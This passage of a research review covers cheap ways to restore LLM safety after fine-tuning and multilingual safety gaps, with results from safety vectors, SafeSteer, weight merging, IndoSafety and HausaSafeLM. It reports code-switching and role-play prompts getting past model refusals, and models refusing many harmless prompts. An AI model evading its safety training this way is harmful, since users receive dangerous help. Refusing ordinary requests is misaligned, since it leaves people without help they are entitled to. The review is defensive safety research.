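The team fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, programming examples or maths problems. The Chinese and Hindi sets had about 50,000 examples each, plus 50,000 in English. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to 550 harmful questions in English, before and after adding the vector. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 2.2%.

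| Training data | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English | 36.0% → 15.0% | 28.9% → 7.1% |
| Hindi and English | 21.2% → 6.2% | 8.0% → 1.3% |
| English | 33.2% → 13.5% | 34.0% → 9.4% |
| Programming | 46.4% → 20.9% | 27.0% → 3.9% |
| Maths | 31.1% → 10.5% | 12.9% → 1.8% |

In four of the five cases here, LoRA did more damage than training all the weights, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. The much larger datasets may be one reason.

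The vector reduced unsafe answers in every case, though it rarely restored the original rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used some of these 550 questions to make the vector, so results on other questions are a fairer test. On HarmfulQA, a separate English benchmark, the vector cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 18.2% to 5.9% in models trained with LoRA, and from 10.6% to 1.5% in models that had all their weights trained. Task scores fell only slightly, but the team didn't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

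Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated the 550 questions into Vietnamese and Chinese, with a proficient speaker correcting each translation. These are the results for the model that they had trained on Chinese and English with LoRA:

| Test language | Original model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 36.0% | 15.0% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.4% | 25.3% |
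| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.7% | 38.9% |

The vector undid about 62% of the increase in English, 65% in Vietnamese and 42% in Chinese. A safety vector can therefore help outside English, but the remaining rates were much higher in the other two languages. Neither is a low-resource language, and although the team trained a model on Hindi, they never tested any model in Hindi.

Liang and colleagues criticise this approach because making the vector requires an unsafe copy of the model, which is itself a risk. They also point out that the vector depends on which harms its data covers, and that adding it changes the weights without fine control over individual languages.

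Later methods try to limit the side effects. *EnchTable* (2025) scales the safety vector to about the size of the change that fine-tuning made. If the vector has length 10 and the fine-tuning change has length 4, the method multiplies the vector by about 0.4. It then adjusts the vector according to how much the vector interferes with what the model has learned. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes adding a steering vector to a small, safety-related part of the weights. Unlike ordinary steering, this doesn't require special software when the model answers.

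### SafeSteer and 100 harmful prompts

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's existing refusals to create a teacher. It compares the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find a refusal direction, then adds this direction at one layer for every token. The resulting teacher refuses everything, including harmless requests.

The method copies only the teacher's preference for certain words, because copying the teacher completely would make the model useless. At each position in the teacher's responses to the 160 harmless prompts, the method compares the teacher's next-token probabilities with the original model's and gives one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probability has risen most. The 50 tokens with the most votes become the safety tokens, which include words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

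The original model then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. Training adjusts its probabilities for the safety tokens only, using this loss at each position:

loss = sum over the 50 safety tokens of p · log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a token, and q is the teacher's probability. If q is 0.8 for "sorry", that token's part of the loss is −0.21 when p is 0.1 and −0.29 when p is 0.3, so training raises p towards 0.3. Above 0.3, this part of the loss rises again, reaching zero at 0.8. Considered on its own, each token therefore moves only part of the way towards the teacher's probability, which should help prevent blanket refusal.

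The table gives the average attack success rate on seven English benchmarks and the average score on five tests of general ability:

| Model | Attack success: before → after | General ability: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The Qwen models improved clearly, but Llama 3 8B hardly changed. All four models already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so these results don't show whether SafeSteer could repair a model that had lost most of its refusals. It might work if fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal intact, as Guo and colleagues argue, but Li and colleagues tested only unmodified chat models. They acknowledge that SafeSteer doesn't suit a purely pretrained model, which has no refusals to amplify.

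Using SafeSteer in Swahili would probably require a new list of safety tokens, because a Swahili refusal uses different words. The method would also need a refusal direction that works in Swahili. Even in English, it uses 420 prompts in total, so the 100 prompts are only part of the data.

The main requirements of these methods are:

| Method | What the developer needs | Languages tested | Must the model already refuse? |
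|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in refusals | A few hundred safety examples | English | No, but it helps |
| Pharmacist | A large safety dataset | English | No |
| Safety vector | A vector made for the same model | English, Vietnamese, Chinese | Yes |
| SafeSteer | 260 harmful and 160 harmless prompts | English | Yes |

For most small developers, mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is the best place to start, because it fits into the training they are already doing and doesn't require access to an unsafe model. Including refusals in the target language would also be sensible. None of the mixing experiments did this, but translated refusals helped considerably in the studies of safety neurons and pathways.

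### What developers do in practice

Hugging Face records give a rough picture of which methods individual fine-tuners use. Taraghi and colleagues collected data on about 835,000 models and found 49,982 with readable settings for LoRA or a similar method, of which 96% used LoRA. Only 640 used Prompt-Tuning and 448 used P-Tuning, the methods that did worst in the team's safety tests.

Few fine-tuners document their data consistently. The most commonly listed dataset, a collection of tweets for classification, was listed for only 432 models. The next four were two sets of general conversations, a set of news articles and a language benchmark. None of the five teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some fine-tuners may have added safety examples without recording them, but a person choosing a model from the site often can't tell.

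Even larger public projects with more resources can produce models with safety gaps in local languages. Apertus v1.5 had gaps in Hausa and Yoruba, and SEA-Lion had them in Singlish. SEA-Lion's adaptation to Southeast Asia may have weakened its refusals, or the Llama model it started from may never have handled Singlish well.

*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"; Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's AI for Good lab adapted an open model to Chichewa and Māori. Microsoft is not a small developer, but the team designed the process for languages with little text and released its code and models. Safety matters in Chichewa because fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, so most would need to use a chatbot in a local language.

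The team first continued pretraining a multilingual model. For each language, they combined web text in that language with translated educational pages and some English. They used a language model to rewrite the text more clearly, and they removed toxic and harmful material. They then trained the model with SFT on instructions in the target language and English, many of them translated. Removing harmful text may reduce what a model learns about harm, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

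To keep the refusals, the team relied on merging weights. They trained the language expert from the pretrained version of the model, not the chat version, and then combined all three:

merged = pretrained + α · (chat − pretrained) + β · (expert − pretrained)

The first difference contains what the model learned in chat training, including its refusals, and the second contains what the expert learned about Chichewa. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model, 1.4 in the chat model and 0.7 in the expert. With α and β both at 1, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The two changes nearly cancel, so some of what the chat model learned may be lost. Lowering β to 0.5 gives 1.25, which keeps more of the chat training but less of the Chichewa.

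Zamir and colleagues write that merging preserves the original model's safety behaviour without further safety training. This is plausible for requests in English, since the Chichewa training never directly overwrites the chat model's refusals. But merging can't supply Chichewa refusals that the chat model never had, and improving the model's Chichewa could make its harmful answers more usable. A developer using this process could add refusals in Chichewa to the expert's SFT data.

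The team recommends a different approach for languages with fewer than about five million words of usable web text, such as Inuktitut. A translation system turns the user's message into English, an existing model answers it, and the system translates the answer back. The model needs no fine-tuning, so it keeps all its English refusals. But those refusals protect Inuktitut speakers only to the extent that the translation preserves what makes a request harmful.

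## Harms and users that cheap methods still miss

Studies of cheap safety methods usually report an average attack success rate on harmful requests translated from English. That average can fall while a model still fails on local slurs, dangerous misinformation or sentences that mix two languages. It can also be low because the model refuses even ordinary questions or answers them with nonsense.

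### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms by how much local knowledge a person needs to recognise them. People almost anywhere recognise a global harm, such as encouraging suicide. A local harm depends on a particular culture or its history. One example is a Filipino prompt that assumes the Badjao, an Indigenous people in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education. An outsider may not know that the education system has left them out.

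Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages and labelled 34% of them as local. The team then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of these languages, using SFT followed by DPO. About 15% of the training examples concerned safety. In separate runs, those safety examples covered global harms, local harms or both:

| Safety examples | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
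|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on both global and local examples cut harmful answers by 64.2% for global prompts and 59.7% for local ones. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that global harms are slightly easier to reduce, but the model had a lower rate of harmful answers on local prompts both before and after training. Training on global examples alone reduced local harms almost as much as training on both. Training on local examples alone reduced both kinds of harm the most, for reasons the team couldn't fully explain. In French, however, harmful answers to local prompts became more common.

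GPT-4 made these judgements, and it may have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers who checked a sample rated 30.5% of the trained model's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% as harmful. The human ratings combine both kinds of harm, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 missed local harms more often. None of the six languages is low-resource.

In the newer test by Neuwinger and colleagues, harmful prompts with local details usually got past refusals less often than translated ones. The localised prompts were useful mainly because they exposed different failures.

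### Poisons described as food in Hausa

A model can give dangerous answers to questions that don't ask for anything harmful. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) questioned the model in Hausa, which has more than 100 million speakers in West and Central Africa. The questions included the health benefits of two common poisons: Fiya-fiya, an insecticide, and Shinkafar Bera, a rodenticide containing aluminium phosphide. The model treated both as safe to eat.

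The published answers suggest that the model hadn't learned the words. It described Fiya-fiya as moringa leaves and Shinkafar Bera as a locust, then began to list what 100 grams of the locust contains. It also gave planting dates for spaghetti and alkaki, a local cake.

Refusal training is unlikely to prevent such answers, because a question about whether something is healthy does not call for a refusal. A guard model that checks prompts would have the same problem. One that checks answers would catch the error only if it could interpret the Hausa product names correctly. The model that answers the question needs to interpret the names correctly or indicate that it can't.

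In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, which included Hausa, the same model almost never gave harmful answers to translated HarmBench prompts. But when Azime and colleagues tested it in ten African languages, an LLM judge gave the model's answers 6.4 out of 100 for linguistic quality, compared with 53.7 in English. A model can do very well on a benchmark of harmful requests and still give dangerous advice about household chemicals.

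Inuwa-Dutse's study shows that this failure occurs, but not how often. It was one person's exploration through a public website, and the paper doesn't give the number of prompts. The questions were also leading, since they assumed the products had health benefits. Inuwa-Dutse argues that thanking the model also weakened its safety behaviour, but reports no comparison without the thanks.

### What safety training left unfixed in Indonesian

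In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit after fine-tuning a model on local safety data. They started with common categories of harm and added Indonesian subjects, including ethnic and religious insults, disputed history and claims about the supernatural.

The team then trained Sailor2-8B, the least safe of ten models in their test, with LoRA on 2,014 prompts and safe answers in formal Indonesian. The test used 500 other prompts in each of four varieties: formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. These are the unsafe answers across all four:

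| Type of harm | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or sensitive information | 126 | 5 | 96% |
| Help with illegal or unethical acts | 142 | 7 | 95% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44 | 3 | 93% |
| Indonesian subjects | 224 | 46 | 79% |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | 77 | 32 | 58% |
| Misinformation | 126 | 61 | 52% |
| All | 739 | 154 | 79% |

Training reduced failures by 79% overall, but the reduction varied by type of harm. It nearly eliminated help with illegal acts, which most refusal benchmarks measure, but removed only about half of the misinformation, because avoiding a false claim requires knowing what is true. Misinformation and Indonesian subjects together made up 69% of the remaining failures.

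The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although the training data contained neither. However, GPT-4o both wrote the safe training answers and judged the results, which may favour the trained model. Azmi and colleagues didn't test the model on harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from excessive caution.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Zhao and colleagues, who developed MPO, argue that safety guidelines are universal principles, so developers can reasonably transfer a model's English safety behaviour to other languages. They cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, which show that the companies apply the same rules to all users, but not that people everywhere agree with those rules.

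The argument is still good for requests such as help with fraud or making weapons, since few communities would want a model to assist. Aakanksha and colleagues' results also support it to some extent, because training on global harms greatly reduced local ones. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that MPO settles cultural disagreements, and they leave aligning models with different cultures' values to future work.

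Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to help define harm. They point to caste-based slurs in South Asia, ethnic targeting in East Africa and sectarian incitement in the Middle East, which systems trained on English often don't recognise. UbuntuGuard partly does this by using questions from African professionals.

Local rules can be controversial too. Azmi and colleagues expect a model to refuse to advocate separating any territory from Indonesia, a rule that a supporter of Papuan independence might call censorship. HausaSafeLM, a Hausa safety dataset, leaves out four categories of harm, including privacy violations and white-collar crime, that its creators considered Western or unimportant locally. Some Hausa speakers would presumably like protection from both. Lucas and colleagues warn that governments could use safety systems for censorship, since at least 22 countries require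 automated content moderation.

A small developer can use common rules for serious crimes and ask local speakers about slurs, insults and stereotypes. Political subjects need more care. The developer could at least publish who wrote the rules and test which legitimate questions the rules block, so that users can see whose judgement the rules reflect.

### Harms that change in translation

A translated benchmark can miss local harms and change the ones it contains. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, studied this with CompositeHarm, a set of 280 English prompts and their translations into five Indian languages. Half are adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. The other half concern context-dependent harms, such as hate speech and misinformation. Students fluent in each language corrected the machine translations.

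Shukla and colleagues report that attack success rose most for the adversarial prompts and more moderately for the contextual ones. The smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that models recognised contextual harms better, because they note that the contextual prompts mainly produced hallucinated or off-topic answers, which don't count as successful attacks.

Their main results combine both kinds of prompt and average across three models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The last column is 100% minus the first two.

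| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Much of this increase came from Llama, whose rate exceeded 45% in both languages, so the other two models must have averaged about 10%. Distance from English, which Shukla and colleagues give as the reason, can't be the whole explanation, because Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and Marathi, where the models did much better.

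The "neither" column includes answers that avoided the harmful request without refusing it. When the researchers asked for help with a phishing email in Kannada, one model replied with facts about the Kannada language and the state of Karnataka. Shukla and colleagues say the share of such unclear answers was much smaller in English, but their own figures show 56.0% in both English and Gujarati. The table supports their claim about harmful answers, but not their claim that unclear answers increased after translation.

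### Dialects and mixed languages

Few safety benchmarks cover dialects, but IndoSafety's 500 parallel prompts show how much the variety of a language matters. These are the shares of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
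| SEA-LION | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |

Colloquial Indonesian usually raised the rate of unsafe answers by only a few points, less than Mustafa and Wu's review suggests, and it lowered the rate for Sailor2. Javanese and Sundanese had a larger effect. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers more than twice as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. A local developer can't assume that a model tested in the national language is equally safe in the country's other languages.

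SEA-Lion had a similar weakness in Singlish before Lim and colleagues gave it safety training. Separate classifiers can also make errors on English dialects. Lucas and colleagues cite their own study of 50 dialects, in which detection of harmful content became substantially less accurate.

The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes IndicJR, a test in 12 Indian languages in which models were less safe in the languages with fewer resources. Requiring models to answer in a fixed data format made them refuse more often but did not prevent harmful answers, so counting refusals in such a test would overstate safety.

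The review also covers code-switching, which means mixing languages within a conversation or sentence. In one study, mixed-language prompts got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 in up to 67% of attempts and GPT-4 in up to 40%. Both models are old. The researchers mixed the languages as an attack, but people in much of Africa switch languages in ordinary speech.

Cheap training may help here even without mixed-language examples. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that each combine several languages. The original model's attack success rate was 18.1%, compared with 14.6% in English and 49.5% in Bengali on MultiJail. DPO reduced the CSRT rate to 5.7% and MPO to 1.6%, although each training pair was in a single language.

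These prompts don't represent how a bilingual person in Lagos or Delhi normally writes, and all of them are harmful. A developer would also need ordinary mixed-language questions, preferably from local users, to test whether the model understands and answers them.

### When refusing more looks like safety

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, show how misleading a perfect refusal rate can be. They created HausaSafeLM and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. One version used 3,000 examples that people had corrected after machine translation, and another added 7,000 uncorrected ones. The team then applied DPO to each. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts:

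| Version | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness (0–100) | Language quality on harmful prompts (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

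The first column is the same for every version because the judge classified each answer only as safe or unsafe, and the team counted every safe answer as a refusal. Many of these answers weren't refusals. The original model seemed safe because it could barely write Hausa. When asked about stealing candles from a shop, for example, it produced a garbled description of the shop.

SFT on the smaller dataset taught the model to write real refusals, but the model also refused 81 of the 200 harmless prompts. The smaller dataset paired harmful requests with safe answers and included no ordinary questions to balance them. After training on the larger dataset, the model still refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

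After DPO, both versions scored almost the same as the original model on every measure in the table, and their sample answers were again incoherent or in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model to judge more precisely when to refuse, but it may instead have undone most of what SFT had taught.

Azime and colleagues call this kind of failure incidental non-assistance, because the model doesn't help but hasn't refused either. They found it often in African languages. Their scores also show which users are most affected:

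| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Speakers of these languages lose little safety when they use Luna, OpenAI's commercial model, but a great deal when they use Llama, a small open model. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model and may have favoured Luna, but the gap between the two is very large. People who can't afford a commercial service, or who need a model that runs offline, would therefore bear much of the harm.

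A model may also refuse a harmless prompt because it didn't understand it. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark in seven African languages, includes 100 harmless prompts partly to detect this problem. More safety data wouldn't fix poor comprehension, and it could make the model refuse even more often.

Adding a guard can create problems for ordinary users by flagging their harmless prompts. On African-language prompts, Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard more often missed harm, while the other guards tended to flag harmless prompts. Lucas and colleagues warn that false flags are especially likely on some subjects. A system may treat a question about Muslim religious practice as extremism, or a discussion of colonial violence as hate speech.

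Over-refusal is sometimes worse in high-resource languages. Apertus v1.5 refused harmless prompts far more often in Chinese than in Hausa, but the small models that Aziz and colleagues tested were more likely to refuse them in low-resource languages. A single over-refusal rate would hide both patterns, so developers need to measure it separately for each language and for sensitive local subjects.

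### Evidence from actual users

This research offers little direct evidence of harm to users. The studies test models on prompts that researchers wrote, generated or selected, so they show how a model can fail but not how often a Hausa speaker receives a dangerous answer in everyday use, or what happens as a result.

Inuwa-Dutse surveyed 61 people about whether the two products were toxic. Sixty knew that they were, and the other didn't recognise the products. This is mildly reassuring, since people who know a product is poisonous are unlikely to believe that it's food. But the survey didn't cover whether anyone had received such advice or followed it, and people might be easier to mislead about an unfamiliar medicine.

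Injuries may have occurred without being documented. To measure the risk, researchers would need conversations that users had agreed to share, or incident reports that record the language and whether the person acted on the answer.

The evidence on unhelpful answers is closer to everyday use because the 200 harmless prompts in the HausaSafeLM study came from native speakers. No version of the model, before or after safety training, scored above 26 out of 100 for helpfulness, so a Hausa speaker with an ordinary question would usually have received a poor answer or none.
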